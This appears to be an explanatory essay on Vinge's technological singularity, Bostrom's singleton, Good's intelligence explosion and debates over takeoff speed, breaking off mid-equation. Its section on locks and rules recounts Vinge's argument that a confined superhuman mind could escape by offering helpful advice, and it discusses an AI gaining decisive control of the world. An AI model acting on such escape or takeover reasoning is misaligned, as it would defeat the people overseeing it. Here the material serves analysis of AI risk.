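# Vinge's Technological Singularity and Bostrom's Singleton in Thinking about AI Risk

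## What the two ideas claim and how they are related

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds more intelligent than any human begin to drive technological progress, and after which the models people use to think about the future stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would make such minds possible within thirty years and that humans would then lose control of progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

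A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, which he thinks is more likely than not. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts how he reached a much larger public with *Superintelligence*, his bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI.

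Vinge's singularity concerns how fast and how far change could go, while Bostrom's singleton concerns who or what would be in charge afterwards. Either can happen without the other, but they are easy to confuse because one familiar story contains both: a laboratory builds an AI, the AI makes itself vastly more intelligent in a few days, and whoever controls it (or the AI itself) controls the world.

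A third term, superintelligence, belongs with these two. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined it as a mind that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A program that plays chess better than everyone alive but does nothing else would therefore not qualify. He deliberately left open what a superintelligence would be made of.

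### From von Neumann to Good

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician, was a pioneer of game theory and electronic computing who had died in 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These made it look as though humanity was nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

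Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence that mentions no thinking machine and no date. He does not quote von Neumann, so the word "singularity" may well be Ulam's own. Vinge, quoting the sentence 35 years later, thought the word was von Neumann's, though he noticed that the conversation seemed to be about ordinary progress, not superhuman intellects.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the regular way it does elsewhere. Sometimes the function grows without limit as it nears the point, and its graph climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line called an asymptote. Near an essential singularity, however close one gets, the function still comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it follows no trend, not even towards infinity. Nobody can now tell whether the two men meant the term that strictly. If they did, it describes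 the failure of prediction better than it describes infinite growth.

Machines came into the picture separately. In 1951 Alan Turing, whom Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in a timeline, thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It goes like this:

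1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design, and better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

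In the passage as Vinge quotes it, Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good's paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean it as a warning. Vinge complained that Good had described the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Good's abstract predicted that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly the direction AI took. It also declined to guess on what principles later machines would work, since other machines would design them. Vinge later made this unpredictability central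 to his own argument.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. If a machine can design a better machine, it follows that there will be a better machine, but not that the improvement will be large or that the next one will come sooner. Good treats the explosion as beyond question, but it depends on quantities he gives no values for.

The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In the broad sense, this means only that AI systems contribute to developing their successors, whether or not the gains accelerate. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a stricter definition in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, requiring that a system improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. They call self-improvement weak when a system gets better within a fixed algorithmic framework, where they expect diminishing returns, and strong when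 its method of improving itself gets better. They judge that nearly all present systems are in the weak class and that none in use has convincingly reached the strong one. Most of the systems they survey, though, are models that revise their own answers, prompts or code. A laboratory that uses one model to help build the next is a different case, but it still counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense.

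Zhang and colleagues describe self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the supposed end state.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* traces his choice of word to physics. His 1993 paper and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, spread the term. By then people were using it for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one, in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,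 which supported his work.

**Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, holds that technological change keeps getting faster because each advance helps produce the next, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. According to a LessWrong wiki entry, Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 by projecting forward trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

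**The event horizon** is Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's version, after the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no signal escapes. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will be different in kind, not only in its technology. In the strong form, the future becomes "absolutely unpredictable", because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is that anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at its level.

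**The intelligence explosion** is Good's version. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to about nine more in total before the chain died out. If it were 1.1, there would be more than a hundred improvements per round after fifty rounds. Yudkowsky expects such a process to reach superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

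The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observes, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes both that the period after it is predictable and that superhuman minds will not speed up the trend. Strong unpredictability is also hard to reconcile with the strong explosion, because claiming that the ascent will be steep and will end in superintelligence is already a substantial prediction.

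Yudkowsky's classification slightly oversimplifies Vinge's position. He credits Vinge with coining the word, though Ulam had used it in print in 1958, and places him under unpredictability alone. But Vinge draws on all three ideas. He bases his dates largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, takes the runaway from Good and calls it the essence of the Singularity, and describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". These ideas are consistent because he uses the hardware trend only to date the Singularity, never to describe what comes after it.

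Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, change gets ever faster and has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The moderate sense is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers regards the moderate sense as the core of the idea, and in his reply to commentators he simply equates a singularity with an intelligence explosion. Equating them is convenient but obscures the open question of whether an explosion would make the future unpredictable. It is safer to keep "Singularity" for Vinge's event, the point where greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models fail, and "intelligence explosion" for Good's process.

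### One agency or several

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff might last days or weeks, while a slow one might last years or decades. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a fast takeoff in which a "seed AI" creates a smarter version of itself, which does the same, each cycle quicker than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. He added that the transition would be pivotal "whether abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar".

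That wording pairs speed with the number of winners, which is natural because if one project goes from ordinary to overwhelming in a week, its rivals have no time to respond. Speed would probably lead to a single winner, but it doesn't have to. The two questions are logically separate, and either a fast or a slow transition could end with one winner or several.

| | One agency at the highest level | Several independent powers at the highest level |
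|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | One project wins a fast takeoff and uses its lead to stop every rival from catching up | Many superhuman systems, built by rival firms and states, compete and none can subdue the rest |
| **No singularity** | Human governments form a world state by treaty and give it the means to enforce its rule | AI levels off short of superhuman intelligence, and the world remains divided among sovereign states |

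A singleton could be a world state, the possibility that readers of AI literature most easily forget. Nothing in the concept requires a computer. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow gradually if problems that need worldwide coordination, such as arms races, became more pressing, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Neither body was a singleton, since neither could stop its strongest members from defying it. Part of his case for the singleton hypothesis is a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and regional alliances. Someone who thinks the intelligence explosion is a fantasy could accept all of that part of the argument.

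Vinge describes a future that fits the cell with neither a singularity nor a singleton. He allows that the brain might have far more computing power than most researchers supposed, or that machines might be unable to think at all. Hardware would then stop improving, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up", and the period would look like a golden age that was also the end of progress. Nothing in this future would unite the world's governments. Vinge compares it with Gunther Stent's forecast in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969).

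The two ideas address separate questions, but the answers are connected. Bostrom lists a decisive lead in AI as one route to a singleton, so evidence for a fast takeoff is also some evidence for a singleton. In turn, a singleton that already existed could slow or forbid the research that leads to a singularity.

Vinge says little about any of this. He discusses whether humanity would survive, and suggests that the ways people treat animals are a guide to how superhuman minds might treat people. He also mentions a reviewer's worry that enhancing individual human minds would create "a rather sinister elite". He does not ask whether there would be one power at the top or many, and the new minds he describes would be hard to count, since he expects pieces of a self to be copied and merged. Yet his argument depends on the answer. He says laws against superhuman AI would fail because the advantages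 of automation are so great that a ban merely ensures that "someone else" gets them first. This assumes there is someone else beyond the lawmaker's reach, which would not be true under a singleton.

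## Vinge's 1993 argument, step by step

Vinge wrote his NASA paper as an essay and scattered the argument among anecdotes, reading tips and jokes. In order, the steps are:

1. Computer hardware will go on improving at roughly the pace of recent decades.
2. If it does, at least one of several lines of research will produce an intelligence greater than any human's, probably between 2005 and 2030.
3. Once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will become much faster, and part of it will be the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time.
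4. People's models of the future assume that humans do the inventing, so those models fail once something smarter does it.
5. Automation gives such an advantage to whoever has more of it that no law or custom will stop the research.
6. Nobody can keep a superhuman mind safe by locking it up or by building rules into it.
7. Therefore the Singularity will come, probably by 2030, and the human era will end soon afterwards.

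Steps 1 to 4 are Vinge's case that the Singularity is coming. In steps 5 and 6 he argues that the two obvious responses, banning superhuman minds or controlling them, would fail.

Vinge hardly defends step 4 in 1993. He explains his reason more plainly in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry for *Singularity*. He says the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". This is a much weaker claim than saying nothing could be known.

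### Four routes and one trend

The route most people have in mind is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Vinge lists three more: a large computer network might wake up together with its users, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work.

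That reason is much weaker than it seems because the four routes are not independent. Four independent projects, each with an even chance of success, would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one success. But Vinge says that the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and he added in a later comment on his paper that the biological route does too, indirectly. If hardware stalled, all four would suffer.

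Vinge relied for the hardware trend on Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had estimated the brain's raw computing power in 1988. Vinge later recounted that Moravec had projected that computers able to support roughly human performance would exist by 2010. The 1993 paper also describes a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

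Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits the majority's range almost exactly. This is odd, because he also expected software to lag behind hardware. He thought devising the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would appear only when computers were substantially more powerful than brains. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and software would take longer still, an arrival after 2030 should not have surprised him.

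Vinge gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. A prediction with fixed dates can be proved wrong, and as of late 2026 his window has about four years left. He was less specific in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, where he said that the singularity would happen within fifty years if his ideas about it were true.

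The paper also lists signs that people should see as the event approaches:

- Automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs, until truly productive work belongs to a shrinking elite and technological unemployment finally arrives.
- Ideas spread faster, and even radical ones soon become commonplace. Vinge thought the time a new idea took to reach the wider culture had fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
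- Other artists run into the trouble that science fiction writers already had. He had heard comic book writers worry about how to be spectacular once technology could produce any visible effect cheaply.

These signs are weak evidence, because ordinary technological progress could produce all of them without ever leading to a superhuman mind. Vinge also did not expect them to give much warning of the event itself. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off, perhaps while they were only adjusting some parameters.

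### Why progress would speed up

For step 3 Vinge offers an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. A thicker coat, for example, spreads only if the animals that have it survive the winter. People can simulate the trial in their heads first, and Vinge thinks this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

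This makes one big jump plausible, but it gives less support to the second half of step 3, in which each mind builds a better one faster than the previous mind did. People have had foresight for a very long time and have not used it to make ever cleverer people at ever shorter intervals. A simulation is also only as good as its model of the world, and improving that model often requires slow experiments.

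### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind, and he admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. To show that the difference matters, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

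The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every limit, but it may make the gap between weak and strong superhumanity look wider than it is. People, unlike dogs, can study their own brains and pass on what they learn in writing. A human-equivalent mind with thousands of years to think might work out how to rewire itself, in which case weak superhumanity would lead to strong superhumanity.

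Vinge complains that most speculation about superintelligence imagines a human mind that runs faster. He believes that thinking about the strong kind gives the best guesses about life after the Singularity, and he ends the paper by trying it. He supposes that everything goes well, that humans become their own successors and that death is optional. He argues that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would seem more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that grew would eventually have little fellow-feeling with the mind it started as. He concludes that the new era would not fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

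The fate of anyone left behind is easier to judge in ordinary terms. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but might not be the scariest outcome, since a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of about human ability. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be so single-mindedly devoted to their task that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

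### Locks and rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman minds were near and dangerous. He thought people could still use them safely by physically confining them or building rules into them, and by examining whatever they produced. Vinge rejected both confinement and built-in rules.

Vinge argues against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. The example assumes only weak superhumanity, since the prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time.

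Vinge objects to rules for a different reason. He thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. He does not claim that safe rules are impossible to write.

The two objections are more alike than Vinge acknowledges, because both rely on a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The confined machine escapes by giving advice, so people who never acted on its advice would be safe from that trick, but they would also have built the machine for nothing. Vinge assumes without argument that the loss of usefulness would be large and that no one could make every developer accept it. If the loss were small, or if every developer had to accept it, his case against rules would largely fail.

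### The hope for intelligence amplification

Vinge called the enhancement of people by computers "intelligence amplification", or IA, to contrast it with AI. He thought IA was probably easier than AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Building on ourselves should be easier than first understanding what we are and then making a machine that matches us. Amplification was also already happening, though nobody called it that. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

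Vinge proposed projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, office networks that make a group more effective than its members, and direct links to the brain. Even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. The internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first.

Vinge had hoped this approach would also be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. By the end of the paper he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Besides the worry about an enhanced elite, he noted that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind designed from scratch could be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Even an internet that woke up along with all mankind, he wrote, could be seen as a nightmare.

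In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) set out what would make amplification safer. In a soft takeoff, his term for a slow one, amplification could help researchers keep up with events and let very large numbers of people offer advice, though it might not slow anything down. He accepted a friend's warning about giving godlike powers to creatures with our past, and suggested two partial remedies. Governments should encourage public research on amplification, since nobody could ban secret military research on it, and as many people as possible should benefit from it. He argued that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any one person.

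The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more confident, arguing in 2008 that people need not fear their machines because they will put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so stay a step ahead. Vinge (2010) gives a reason to doubt this in notes for a talk to AI researchers. He says the human side of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. He also says that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, though it could come gradually. On this view, the pace of change and how many people share in it matter more to safety than whether the new minds start out as people.

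### How it might fail to happen

Vinge allowed for two obstacles in 1993. The first was that machines might be unable to think, as the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued in different ways. The second was that the brain might be unexpectedly powerful, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of matching it. In either case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s.

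The second case depends on computer power levelling off. If computers had kept doubling in power every eighteen months, they would have closed even a ten-billion-fold gap in about fifty years, so a powerful brain alone would only have postponed the Singularity. Vinge dealt with Penrose in a similar way, according to Damien Broderick in *Excerpts from The Spike*. If neurons exploit some unknown quantum effect, engineers can learn to exploit it too, perhaps after some extra decades, and one still has to ask what they, or the machine, will build five months later.

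His later talks put the likely failure in software. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, proposed a half-joking "Murphy's counterpoint" to Moore's law, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

effectiveness = k × log(hardware power)

Every doubling of computing power would then add the same amount to a computer's effectiveness. A computer a million times as powerful as some baseline machine would be only twice as effective as one a thousand times as powerful. Exponential growth in hardware would produce linear growth in what people could do with it, without a runaway.

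Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, traced the consequences of this failure. In this scenario, ambitious software projects fail so badly that customers abandon them regardless of how much they have spent. Customers then stop wanting faster chips they can't use, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails without reaching a physical barrier, and materials research stagnates for lack of better computers. People come to call these years the "Age of Failed Dreams", and by 2040 elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is.

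This makes step 1 depend partly on step 2, because hardware improves only while software gives people a reason to buy it. Observers can also count failed automation projects or check whether demand for new chips is falling, and both are more definite than the signs of approach.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge also described a world without the Singularity more darkly than he had in 1993, when he expected it to look like a golden age. He considered three futures: a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He feared the last was much more plausible than the golden age, and urged cheap access to space so that humanity could build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Even a quiet future without the Singularity did not wholly appeal to him, and he told commentators on his ideas that ten thousand years of legacy software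 was almost as intimidating as anything else they were discussing.

### What he kept and what he changed

In his 1983 *Omni* column, Vinge said only that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own. He predicted that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was thinking partly about science fiction, and wrote that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. He had first used "singularity" in this sense on a conference panel in 1982. He added the years, the four routes and the case against confinement in the 1993 paper.

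Vinge never withdrew the dates. In *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge (2008) stood by 2030 provided that no catastrophe intervened, and in 2010 he told his audience that he still held to the schedule. In the notes for his talks, he calls the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. Stewart Brand's summary of the 2007 talk, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, drops the adjective and reports that Vinge thought it the most likely outcome of all. The omission is important because a person can hold the qualified view and still think that a catastrophe is more likely than a Singularity.

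Vinge's 2008 essay splits the network route in two. Either humanity and its databases together amount to a superhuman being, or the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects do, a version he called Digital Gaia. Vinge also conceded that Brooks's objection that computation may be the wrong way to think about what brains do could be a "showstopper." He replied that the relevant research covers much more than formal computation.

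He also became more specific about speed. In 1993 he wrote that the runaway might come "in the blink of an eye". In 2005 he defined a hard takeoff as a transition that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and has no obvious precursors, and called it "a Very Bad Thing" because it would leave no time for rational planning. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage from the 2008 essay in which a research group's experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours.

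He gave two weak reasons for taking this seriously. One was the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. Slammer shows how fast a finished program can copy itself onto vulnerable machines, but its spread required no new discoveries. The other was the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals could. That is a reason to expect much faster change, but not to expect it to take only hours.

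By 2010 Vinge preferred a different precedent, the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He now expected many new kinds of mind, and asked whether the "first-movers" would block the rest. In these essays and talks, that question is the closest he comes to Bostrom's question about who would be in charge.

### What kind of claim each step is

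Steps 1 and 2 are mainly empirical. Chip makers' results provide evidence about the hardware trend, and Vinge's date can be checked at the end of 2030, unless the superhuman mind turns out to be a network whose existence people can argue about, as he thought possible. But step 2 also contains a conceptual claim, that something other than a brain can have a mind. Searle objects to that claim, but step 3 could hold even if he is right, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would still speed up progress. Step 3 is also empirical, though in 1993 Vinge could support it only with analogies.

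Step 4 is conceptual. No experiment will show that a less intelligent mind cannot foresee what a more intelligent one will do, and whether the claim holds depends largely on how detailed a prediction must be to count. Step 5 is a political claim about how states and firms behave when a rival might get ahead. Step 6 combines the technical and psychological question of whether a confined mind could talk its way out with the political argument that safe machines lose to unsafe ones. The political argument fails if governments can restrain the competition.

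## When self-improvement would run away

Good moved from the claim that a machine could design a better machine straight to the claim that an explosion would follow, and Vinge's third step has the same gap. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill it by setting the argument out in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

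1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is far more cautious than Vinge's talk of a transition within hours.

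Chalmers has two main arguments for premise 1. The brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Also, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI, because some ways of making an intelligent being are hard to improve. Chalmers points out that getting better at sexual reproduction does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, and developers build today's leading systems with machine learning.

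### The proportionality thesis

The explosion happens at premise 3. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

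Now suppose each gain is half as large as the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Chalmers gives this pattern as an example of diminishing returns. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for the 49 generations, which would take less than thirty years if each took seven months. One kind of machine that keeps improving would be enough.

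Chalmers's argument requires that some capacity, perhaps programming skill, can be used to improve itself, and that the capacities people care about improve along with it. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers treats the second condition as an open question. A machine that became vastly better at writing programs might not become much better at making peace, although it might be able to design another machine that was better at it.

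In support of proportionality, he expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that produce much more than a 10% gain in the next generation. Even among people, he says, the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect a long period of accelerating growth afterwards.

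Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. It comes from a single moment near the birth of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is little evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support. The thesis may still be true, so Thorstad adds five reasons to doubt that explosive growth would last.

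In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a good fit to past growth is not enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued as before. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

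Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

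Thorstad takes his most relevant case from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied the research behind Moore's law. They found that improvement became harder between 1971 and 2014, as the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold. The law held for so long only because firms kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad uses this finding against Bostrom, who had assumed that computers kept doubling in capacity under a roughly constant research effort. On that assumption, improvement becomes easier as machines improve, which is how his model reaches infinity.

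His third reason is bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, improving the rest can't make it more than ten times faster. AI research also has slow steps, including mining materials, building chip factories and generating power. Speeding up research tenfold would still be an enormous change, so such a bottleneck is better evidence against unlimited growth than against fast growth.

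Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely creates heat that is hard to remove. Chalmers had already conceded that physics rules out endless improvement, but he argued that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence, so the limits may lie far above us. Thorstad argues that growth slows while people look for ways around a limit, even if it is not the final one.

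His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

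### The growth equation

Diminishing returns and feedback pull in opposite directions, and a simple equation shows which of them wins. Let A be some measure of AI capability. The usual assumption is that A grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

growth of A per year = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its growth, so A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its growth. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its growth, and the equation has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite.

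With A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year, all three paths below begin at the same level and the same speed.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With t in years, the formulas for the columns are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

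The doubling times show why the right-hand column ends. When r is 1.5, A takes about seven months to double, then five months, then three and a half. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the endless series adds up to exactly two years. When r is 1, every doubling takes about 8.3 months. When r is 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. A still passes every level eventually, so this growth "fizzles" only compared with an exponential.

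Even with r above 1, the asymptote can be far off. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the latest date it can arrive. With A and k both starting at 1, the wait in years is 1/(r − 1), or two years for r = 1.5, ten for r = 1.1 and a hundred for r = 1.01. The curve can also be hard to distinguish from an exponential early on. After 1.9 years with r = 1.1, A has reached only 8.2, compared with 6.7 for the exponential.

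### Where r comes from

In this equation r could be any number. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work derives it from an older theory of economic growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced semi-endogenous growth theory in 1995 to describe how research improves technology when ideas get harder to find. Its central equation is:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

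A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The other two terms describe what holds research back:

- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 62%, because some of them duplicate work or spend time coordinating.
- β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly the pool of easy ideas runs out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29%, provided that the number of researchers stays the same.

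With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, technology still grew exponentially because the number of people did too.

AI could change this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so the research workforce equals C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this for L gives:

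growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

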